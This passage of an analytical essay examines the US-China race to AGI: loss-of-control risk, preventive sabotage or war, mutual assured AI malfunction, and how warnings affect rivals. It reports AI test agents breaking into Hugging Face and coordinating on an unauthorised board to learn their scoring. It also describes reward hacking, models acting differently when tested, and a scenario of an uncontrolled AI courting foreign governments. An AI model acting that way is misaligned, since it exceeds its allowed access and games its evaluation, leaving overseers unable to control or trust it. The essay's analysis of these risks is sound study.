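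This is the best argument for people who worry about loss of control to race, but it depends heavily on the numbers. If the rival's risk were 20%, racing would raise the overall risk from 15% to 20%. If the careless rival sped up until the two were level again, the overall risk would be at least 30%.

Each side can also believe the other is the careless one. Writing in Time in 2023, the AI researcher Katja Grace compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, that Bob might sprint anyway, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

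It isn't clear that China would be less careful than the United States. Amodei expects Chinese projects to take more risks, but *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a recent speech. The danger could also come from elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If one project is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk to everyone depends on the least cautious one.

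Like Aguirre, Grace thought that AI itself might win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about decisive strategic advantage, which a state can have only if it stays in control of its AI. This is a good reason not to equate finishing first with winning, but how much it counts against racing depends on how likely the state is to lose control. A government that puts that chance at 5% still expects to keep control.

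Someone who thinks AGI is very hard to control should also think a lasting Chinese dictatorship over the world is less likely. If China built AGI and lost control of it, the result might be terrible for Americans, but it wouldn't be Chinese world domination. The fears about surveillance, coercion and lock-in apply only if China finishes first and stays in control.

An uncontrolled AI might even exploit the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests it could send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world, an offer a frightened government might accept.

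### Evidence on loss of control

Experts disagree widely about the danger. Grace reported in Time that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance that the effects of AI with high-level intelligence would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Rendall and colleagues report that in the larger 2023 survey, 40% of researchers gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an AI that seeks power may not get it. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large risk to humanity's survival or that it posed none.

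It is easier to explain how people could lose control of an AI system than to estimate how likely that is. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for doing well on some measure of what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to score well. Training rewards behaviour, but developers mostly can't see the reasons behind it, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. Many of the best systems can also detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes good test results less reassuring.

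In 2026, some of this happened outside a laboratory exercise. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation and OpenAI's own report as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

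This incident makes it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. A leading American company failed to contain hundreds of its own agents and took a week to realise it, which also weakens the assumption that a careless developer would be foreign. But the agents seem to have been seeking information about a test, not lasting power, and the incident doesn't show that they could have resisted a determined attempt to shut them down. A superintelligence that could resist shutdown would be far more dangerous.

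The incident is less helpful for deciding whether to race. The decision rule depends on how much racing raises the risk, and a single incident can't show whether a slower company would have avoided it. If the main cause was hasty engineering, such as test environments with weak barriers, a few more months of work might prevent most incidents of this kind. If the main cause was training systems to pursue rewards, extra time would help only if researchers used it to find a better method.

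## When fear of a rival's AGI could lead to sabotage or war

A government that expects to lose the race to AGI could try to stop its rival by sabotaging a training run, cutting off the supply of chips or bombing data centres. An attack is preventive if the attacker wants to keep the rival from becoming much stronger later, and pre-emptive if the attacker thinks the rival is about to strike. RAND studied both kinds after September 2001, when American leaders promised to hit potential adversaries before they attacked. The Lowy Institute commentary on AGI uses "preemption" differently, to mean launching an unfinished and unsafe AGI so that the rival can't deploy one first.

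### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

War destroys lives and property, so two states can usually find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war.

James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight. One of his explanations is that states know more about their own strength than about the enemy's and have reasons to bluff, so they can disagree about who would win. AI could make such disagreements worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems, and that both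 sides might go to war expecting to win.

Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a state that will be stronger later can't credibly promise to keep it. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war even if each state knows exactly how strong the other is.

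For example, suppose states A and B share something worth 1 in each of two years. If they go to war, each loses 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on. A has an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but B will have AGI next year, and A's chance will then be only 20%. If A fights now, it can expect 1.5 (0.8 × 2 − 0.1). To keep the peace, B can offer A at most everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year B will give A no more than A could expect from fighting then, which is 0.1 (0.2 × 1 − 0.1). Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, so A attacks.

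Both would do better than by fighting if B could guarantee A a total of 1.6 over the two years, which would leave B with 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it can expect from war. But A has no way to hold B to that promise once B is stronger. If A's chance of winning fell only from 60% to 40%, B could offer enough in the first year to prevent war.

A state with a large lead in AI could likewise promise to leave its rival's government alone, but nothing would force it or its later leaders to keep the promise. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments. That help would probably come too late, since the weaker state has to decide before its rival has AGI whether to attack.

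### How sure a government would have to be

A simpler calculation can be used to estimate roughly how likely a rival's dominance must be before an attack seems worthwhile. Suppose a state values its current position at 0.5, subjection to its rival at 0, and the outcome of a war that stops the rival at 0.1. If the chance that the rival becomes dominant is q, waiting is worth 0.5 × (1 − q), which is less than 0.1 only if q is above 80%.

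The threshold is much lower if the government thinks subjection would be worse than a ruinous war, or if it can stop the rival with a limited attack that leaves it with 0.4.

| Value of subjection | Value after the attack | Attack pays if the rival's dominance is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 (war) | 80% |
| −1 | 0.1 (war) | about 27% |
| 0 | 0.4 (limited attack) | 20% |
| −1 | 0.4 (limited attack) | about 7% |

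These numbers are invented, and the calculation makes attacking look better than it is because it assumes that the attack always works. If a limited attack had only a 50% chance of working, and a failure left the rival as likely to become dominant as before, the 20% threshold would rise to 40%.

It also leaves out retaliation. If a limited attack always worked but had a 50% chance of leading to full-scale war, its value would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 and the threshold would rise to 50%. With both problems together, the attack wouldn't be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to become dominant.

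Besides attacking or waiting, a government could also negotiate, copy the rival's technology or prepare to live with it. If it waited a few months, it might learn whether the rival's AI was as good as it feared, but by then it might have lost the chance to attack.

### From a reason to race to a reason to attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. Without defending either assumption, they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect China and Russia to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and perhaps to attack it before it succeeds.

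An all-out nuclear war would be as disastrous for the attacker as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a more limited attack, such as a cyberattack or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, though they don't rule out tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker would be relying on the United States also wanting to keep the war small.

They think a state could race without much risk of war only if one of three conditions held. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the state would lose its main reason to race. The state might hide its progress, but that would be hard because a project of this size uses so much electricity, equipment and skilled labour. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

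China's lag of six to nine months could satisfy the third condition if its leaders expect to catch up or to steal what they need. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma, because a rival that can steal the technology will keep pace, while one that can't has more reason to attack. Better security could therefore make an attack more likely, and moving the work to one heavily guarded site would give the attacker a single target.

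This is a strong argument against people who think the winner will dominate the world and the loser will do nothing about it. But a state can have a good reason to race without an equally good reason to attack. Racing may help a state even if it can't damage its rival's project, whereas an attacker has to succeed and then survive the response. The argument is also weak against someone who wants America to stay ahead because AI will make it richer and somewhat stronger. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

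### Reasons to expect restraint

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways AGI might lead to a preventive war and conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

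The analysis, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, lists four factors a government has to consider: how it expects the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt most of these beliefs, but an official who held them all would have a motive to attack even if they were false.

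Burdette and Demelash also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and might use it to plan a better attack, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to rely on a forecast. The greater danger may therefore come from the state that reaches AGI first. The United States might have posed a similar danger if Truman had listened to those who wanted to use its atomic monopoly before it ended.

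Rendall and colleagues give two reasons, besides officials' disbelief in superintelligence, to doubt that a state would attack to stop a rival's AGI. A cyberattack might not stop the project. A strike on data centres might work better, but America and China both have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research.

Nuclear retaliation seems to be the strongest of these reasons, because it would still matter even if officials changed their minds about AI. Their disbelief may not last, now that defence officials have heard forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. By then there might be little time to check the evidence or negotiate.

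They also cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as a case where the United States risked nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage. Kennedy did take that risk, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some advisers wanted, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. In return for the removal of the Soviet missiles, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles as they left, but a state that promised to stop training an AI model would find it much harder to prove that it had stopped.

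### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some writers want governments to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this should deter every state from trying. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect devastating retaliation.

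A state would have two motives for sabotaging a rival's AGI project. The rival could use AGI to dominate everyone else, or the project could go wrong and produce an AI that nobody can control. The state could start with covert operations that spoil a training run, so that the finished model performs badly and its makers don't know why. If that failed, the state could damage the rival's data centres.

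Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep such attacks from getting out of hand. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to know whether it threatens them.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend this partly as a warning to Americans. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They reply that satellites could easily spot such a project, that an attack could destroy it, and that China wouldn't wait for it to succeed. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask how Washington would respond if Beijing were about to build AI that could improve itself. They don't think a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities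 it would prohibit and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival's software will soon be able to do. Attacking too early may start a conflict over a harmless project, and attacking too late may achieve nothing.

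In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised the related doubts that a government may not know how far its rival has got, whether the rival has crossed a line that justifies sabotage, or how much delay sabotage would cause. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, is more sympathetic. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that the idea could deter rivals only after changes, including clearer limits that take effect while there is still time to act.

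Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that their case doesn't depend on closely resembling mutual assured destruction. They suggest drawing the line at AI research that runs without people, and expect that spies can watch for it because AI companies are poorly protected. They add that a threat can deter a state even if it doesn't know exactly when its rival would act.

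Uncertainty about the line might make a cautious government stop early, but it could also lead an overconfident one to go too far. The proposed line is also hard to find. At Anthropic, AI is already speeding up research, but people still make the most important contributions. If the human share shrinks a little every month, a Chinese intelligence officer would have trouble naming the month in which research became automatic.

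Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position. If so, the threat of sabotage doesn't seem to be slowing anyone down. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it may soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which would be odd to advertise if it expected foreign sabotage in response. The threat may become more effective later, when governments take superintelligence more seriously, but it would then also be more dangerous.

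*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, proposes replacing threats of preventive attack with mutual restraint, assurances to the other side, and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience, and the earlier calculation shows why it could help. If preparation meant that a rival's dominance would leave a state with an outcome worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for a limited attack would rise from 20% to 50%, and full-scale war would never be worthwhile. Resilience also doesn't require either government to trust the other, though it would do little good if superintelligence could overcome every defence.

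### The Chinese bomb and other nuclear targets

Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe this episode in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also looked at air strikes and covert sabotage, and discussed commando raids with Taiwan's government.

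Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power, because American forces would still be vastly superior. He also thought an attack would do serious political damage and would probably only delay the programme, since China could rebuild and the Americans might not have found all the sites. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. But if the two countries were already fighting for other reasons, they would look closely at striking the sites. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

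American intelligence analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. An attack that destroyed only the suspected plutonium reactor would therefore not have prevented the test. Data centres are easier to find than secret reactors, but an attacker would also need to know which data centre held the important model and whether copies existed elsewhere.

The United States did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them. Both cases suggest that governments can seriously discuss a preventive attack without launching one.

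But American officials held back in 1964 partly because they thought they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Officials who expected a rival's AGI to end their country's independence would not have that reason for restraint. The danger of retaliation, though, would be far greater now than in 1964.

Other governments have attacked foreign nuclear facilities. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states carried out or considered such attacks. They found that states were more likely to do so if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the country with the facilities was highly autocratic. An American official could see all three conditions in China's case, although the two countries haven't fought a war since Korea.

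Attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that this pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, American estimates of how far this had set back Iran's program ranged from a few months to about two years.

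None of these targets belonged to a state with nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if America or China attacked the other. A short delay could also matter more in an AI race than in these cases. Israel had to worry that Iraq would eventually get a bomb, whether it took three years or six. If China is seven months behind, sabotage that delayed every leading American company by eight months would put China in front.

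China would have to hit several companies at once to manage this, because otherwise another American company could take the lead. The sabotage would also have to ruin work that the companies couldn't restore from backups. The United States would have the motive and the means to sabotage Chinese laboratories in return, so China might not keep its one-month lead for long.

### Taiwan

Competition over AI could also lead to war over Taiwan and its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

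If Chinese leaders believed that an American AGI would put Taiwan permanently out of reach, they might decide to act while they still could. This is a version of the commitment problem, because the United States could promise not to use AGI to help Taiwan become formally independent, but China couldn't enforce the promise later. Americans might also fear that China would use AGI to take the island, and respond by arming Taiwan faster or committing more firmly to defend it. China could then see those steps as a reason to act sooner.

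China might also see blockading Taiwan as a safer way to slow American AI than bombing data centres in Texas, because it would cut off new chips without an attack on American soil. But American companies could keep using the chips they already had, so a blockade would do little to stop a project a few months from superintelligence. It would matter much more if the race had several years to run. China would also lose chips and trade, and the United States might decide to break the blockade by force.

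Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would be of limited use to China, because they depend on foreign equipment, materials and expertise, and fighting could easily wreck them. China might still think it had gained if losing the factories hurt America more than it hurt China. American export controls add to this temptation because they limit what China can buy from the best factories, so China would lose less if they stopped working.

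A war that began for other reasons could also lead to attacks on AI data centres. In 1964, President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites but were willing to reconsider if fighting broke out. Leaders in Washington or Beijing could think the same way about data centres during a war over Taiwan, since they would already have accepted much of the danger that normally deters them.

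China wanted Taiwan long before the AI race began. If it blockaded the island during a close race, American officials might not be able to tell whether it wanted Taiwan itself or the chips made there. They would have more reason to fight if they thought that losing the chips would make them lose the race and lead to Chinese domination.

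## How warnings of catastrophe could change what states do

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, because states that merely think AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage have a motive to stop each other from getting it. Warnings of catastrophe could spread that belief. The argument that they make war more likely has five steps:

1. Leaders come to believe the warning.
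2. They change their policies because of it.
3. The rival notices and infers that they are hostile.
4. The rival responds in kind.
5. Its response makes war more likely, and doesn't just intensify the competition.

Werner (2024) points out in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that when AI companies warn the US government about China, Chinese leaders hear the warnings too. If those leaders accept that coming second means permanent subjugation, they will want to catch up. If they can't, they may try to stop AI development altogether, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips.

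A warning would cause a war only if all five steps happened. If each had a 60% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of war would be about 8%. That would still be alarming for a war between nuclear powers, but warnings may not account for all of that risk, because some of the steps might happen even if nobody gave a warning.

### A sentence spoken to Congress and read in Beijing

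Suppose the head of an American AI company tells a Senate committee, "If China gets AGI first, it will rule the world, so we must do whatever it takes to win." The senators may not believe him, because they often hear alarming testimony from people who want money or because they think superintelligence is science fiction. He may also be repeating a fear they already had. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how people talk about AI, treats such language as a measure of opinion, but adds that opinion makers use it to justify new investments and policies. If such language both reflects opinion and shapes it, it is hard to tell how much effect one speech has.

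Senators who did believe him might pay for data centres, tighten export controls on chips, or reject a safety law that would slow American companies down. But governments often talk about a race without acting as if they were in one. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that really expected to be subjugated if it came second would be very unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it win. Werner would answer that a warning can change policy even if few people take it literally. She thinks competition with China is essentially the only argument for government spending on AI that now wins support from both parties.

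The best objection to the whole chain is that states watch chips and budgets more closely than speeches, which are easy to make. It applies when an analyst in Beijing reads the transcript. Suppose she first thinks there is a 30% chance that America wants to dominate China and a 70% chance that it is only protecting itself. She would expect testimony like this with 90% probability from a country seeking domination and 60% from a frightened one, because chief executives in a frightened country also want subsidies. Reading the transcript should therefore raise her estimate that America wants domination from 30% to 39%. If she instead discovered a secret military AI project, and thought such a project four times as likely in a country seeking domination, her estimate should rise from 30% to 63%.

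The testimony could matter more if it changed how she interpreted something ambiguous. A huge data centre in Texas might be used to run chatbots or to design weapons, and she may be more likely to suspect weapons after reading that America will do whatever it takes. The same words would also matter more if the president said them, because he can order the policy he describes.

The analyst might also learn something about AGI without changing her mind about America. She might reason that if an executive who knows the technology well thinks it will decide who rules the world, China should want it more than it does. The sentence could therefore intensify the race even if nobody in Beijing found it hostile.

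China may already be doing most of what it would do in response to such warnings. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) notes that in 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A country short of chips also can't speed up at will. Werner reports that China retaliated against American chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and has announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. This is good evidence that China responds to American policy, but much weaker evidence that it responds to American speeches.

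Even fierce competition need not end in war. Rival states can increase their research budgets for years without moving closer to fighting. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) found it hard to see how errors of judgment could start a nuclear war when both sides knew how destructive it would be.

But Jervis also gave a reason to worry about warnings of subjugation. States go to war more often from fear of what will happen if they don't than from hope of gain. Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they thought events were moving against them, and many Germans saw the alternatives as "world power or decline". Japan's leaders overestimated their chances in 1941, but Jervis thinks they might have attacked even without expecting to win, because they equated dominating China with national survival. Pessimism about the future can also make leaders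 exaggerate their chances of winning now, since otherwise they would have to admit that their problem had no solution.

Jervis adds that states are prone to fight when they think a small loss will lead to a series of larger ones, and that they are often wrong about this. American leaders feared that defeat in Vietnam would spread communism across Southeast Asia, which mostly didn't happen. An AGI lead might be an exception, because an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one. A leader who expects an intelligence explosion has a better argument for acting early than the Americans had in Vietnam, but may still be mistaken about the facts.

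### The security dilemma

An analyst can't easily tell whether America is acting from fear or ambition, because it would build much the same things in either case. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), Jervis examined the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This can happen even if both states only want to be left alone. Suppose America builds a data centre to protect its power grid from Chinese hackers. The same computers could attack China's grid, so China builds a data centre too, and America is no safer despite having spent a lot of money.

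According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder if defence is easier than attack, and if states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The warning that the first AGI will rule the world implies that no defence will work. AI also makes defensive and offensive preparations hard to tell apart, because a model that can find a flaw in software can help either to repair it or to exploit it. Anyone who believes the warning should therefore expect the dilemma to be at its worst.

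Jervis also concluded from the prisoner's dilemma that states are more likely to cooperate when each would lose little if the other cheated and gain little by cheating itself. Cooperation is also more likely when both would gain a lot by cooperating and lose a lot if neither did, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Warnings about the rival mostly make cooperation less likely, because they make the rival's cheating seem likelier and more harmful. Warnings about the technology can help by convincing both governments that they will suffer if neither holds back.

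### Firmness that provokes and weakness that invites attack

Jervis describes two ways misjudging a rival can lead to war. In the spiral model, often associated with the First World War, two states could settle their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility. Each makes threats to keep the peace, which frighten the other into doing the same. In the deterrence model, associated with the Second World War, an aggressive state underestimates other countries' willingness to fight. It may have taken their earlier offers of compromise for weakness. Jervis cautions that neither war fits its model very well, and he thinks Hitler would have gone to war even if he had understood his opponents.

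The same warning can be harmful in one model and useful in the other. Suppose Americans hear that a Chinese AGI would be a catastrophe, and respond by spending more on AI and sending more weapons to Taiwan. If China mainly fears for its own safety, it will probably arm itself too, and both countries will be in more danger. If China intends to coerce its neighbours and doubts that America would resist, the American response may deter it. Werner accepts a version of this argument. She thinks AI companies could reasonably raise the alarm if China were developing AI as fast as it could while Washington lagged behind, though she didn't think that was the situation in 2024.

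The table gives an invented chance of war for each policy.

| American policy | China is mainly afraid | China wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Conciliation | 2% | 10% |
| Firmness | 5% | 4% |
| Firmness with reassurance | 3% | 5% |

If America had to choose between conciliation and firmness, firmness would be safer only if the chance that China wants to dominate were above one in three. Two officials could therefore agree about every number in the table and still disagree about policy, because one thought that chance was 20% and the other 60%. Jervis likewise thinks supporters of the two models disagree mainly about what the other state wants, which historians sometimes can't establish even after reading its records.

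He recommends policies that won't fail disastrously if a state has guessed wrong about its rival. The state should combine threats with promises, and show that it is willing both to fight and to consider the other side's interests. With the numbers above, firmness with reassurance is the safest choice if the chance that China wants to dominate is between about 17% and 67%. It is hard to carry out in practice, because an aggressive rival may take a reassuring speech as weakness, while a frightened rival may stop believing the speech when it sees a new weapon.

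Jervis thinks states overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume everyone else knows it too, so they see no innocent reason for the other side to arm. They also notice threats more than concessions, which are usually less dramatic. He gives the example of Richard Perle, an American defence official, who said the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions. Perle reasoned that America would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive, and would only have wasted money if they weren't. He left out the possibility that the weapons would make a frightened Soviet Union more dangerous. Someone who says racing to AGI can do no harm if China turns out to be peaceful makes the same mistake.

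This bias matters for warnings about the rival. If the evidence supported a 25% chance that China wanted to dominate, but years of alarming testimony had led officials to put it at 50%, they would choose firmness when conciliation was safer. In a country that had ignored a real danger, the same testimony might make officials' estimates more accurate.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, suggests when concessions and firmness are risky. Concessions are most likely to backfire if the other state is an aggressor and knows it, if it is strong, or if the concession gives it resources it can use to take more. Firmness is riskier if the other state sincerely thinks its demands are legitimate. Some conditions of both kinds are present in the American dispute with China. China is strong, and help with AI could make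 it stronger. But it regards its claim to Taiwan as entirely legitimate, so it may see American firmness there as aggression.

It would be hard to prove afterwards that a warning had started a spiral. Jervis points out that growing hostility can reveal a conflict without having caused it. America and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats during the 1930s, but he thinks the main problem was that Japan was determined to dominate China and America was determined to stop it. If America and China went to war after years of warnings about AI, people could argue either that the warnings had helped cause the war or that they had correctly predicted it.

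### Securitisation, threat inflation and self-fulfilling prophecy

Werner describes what AI companies are doing as securitisation, an idea that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998). To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their nation, in order to justify measures that they wouldn't normally accept. It works only if the relevant audience agrees. The executive in the Senate example has tried to securitise Chinese AI, and he has succeeded if the senators exempt his data centres from environmental laws because they think the nation's survival is at stake.

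Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone is convinced. It differs from securitisation, since a government facing an invasion can securitise the danger without exaggerating it. Rendall and colleagues think some Americans may be deliberately inflating the threat from China, while others probably believe what they say. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The paper compares this to past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. It also quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, though they may still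 be true.

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term in a 1948 essay, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money. He thought wars could start similarly, if two nations were convinced that war was inevitable and kept arming against each other. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection think the "arms race" idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself.

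Believing a warning about a rival can make only part of it come true. "China is racing us to AGI" might be false today and become true in two years if Americans sped up because they believed it and China followed. The people who gave the warning could then cite China's crash programme as proof that they had been right. But whether "the winner will rule the world" is true depends on how long a lead would last and whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Believing that claim can't make it true, though it may cause a war.

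A warning about the rival may involve securitisation, threat inflation and self-fulfilling prophecy, or only one of them. An official could describe a real Chinese project accurately and still persuade Congress to take emergency measures, which would be only securitisation. It would be unfair to call the official dishonest, though the measures might still be dangerous.

### Race talk and an actual race

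In an earlier paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the philosopher Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the risks of describing AI development as a race from those of an actual race. They worry that such talk could lead to cutting corners on safety and governance, and make conflict more likely. They acknowledge that it partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

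Race talk can do harm even if nobody is racing. A company that wrongly thinks a competitor is a month behind may skip safety tests, just as it would if it were right. *Killer Apps* argues that the real danger for each country is a rush to deploy unsafe AI because everyone thinks there is a race. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* describes how belief in a race may also prevent international agreements, and how their absence then increases suspicion and speeds up the race. The AI Now Institute, which borrows Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "politics of fear", adds that talk of a contest between Chinese and Western values draws on a long history of anti-Asian racism.

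A race could also happen without anyone talking about one. Companies might compete for profit, or two governments might build AGI in secret while their diplomats praised cooperation. The safety risks would be much the same, and milder speeches wouldn't reduce them. Silence could even be dangerous if it meant that one government discovered the other's project suddenly and had little time to ask what it was for.

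Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, ones that might encourage people to cooperate. Changing the description would help most if the way people talk about AI were driving the competition. If profit and military advantage were driving it, governments would also need agreements that changed what each side stood to gain.

### What warnings about the technology do

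Warnings that AI could escape everyone's control describe a danger that America and China share. In 2023, many leading AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named no country as the enemy. Lauwaert (2026) argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. On this view, a government doesn't have to trust its rival's values to want restraint, because it would also be a victim if its own AI escaped control.

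Warnings about AGI also draw attention to its power. An AI that could defeat all of humanity could presumably defeat the Chinese or American army, if someone managed to control it. A leader might focus on that power and assume that his own engineers could handle the danger.

The earlier formula for the highest risk worth taking to build AGI alone, W/(W + D), shows how this could happen. Suppose a leader scores winning (W) at 10 and the harm from losing control (D) at 100, and thinks the chance of losing control is 5%. His threshold is about 9%, so he builds AGI. A scientist then persuades him that the chance is 20%, which should stop him. But if her description of superintelligence also convinces him that winning is worth 50, his threshold rises to 33%, and he carries on even though he accepts her estimate of the risk.

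Such a leader might have stopped if the warning had focused more on why control is difficult and less on what a controlled superintelligence could do. The warning couldn't leave out a superintelligence's power entirely, though, because that power is part of why losing control would be so bad.

If the leading country calls for everyone to slow down, the rival may also suspect that the call is a trick to help the leader stay ahead.

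Suppose the executive had instead told the Senate, "If anyone builds AGI now, they will probably lose control of it." The analyst in Beijing would have less reason to think that America was hostile. But if his company was still building AGI, she might conclude that he didn't believe his own warning, or thought the danger applied only to other people. A pause that outsiders could verify would be more convincing, because America would be giving up part of its lead.

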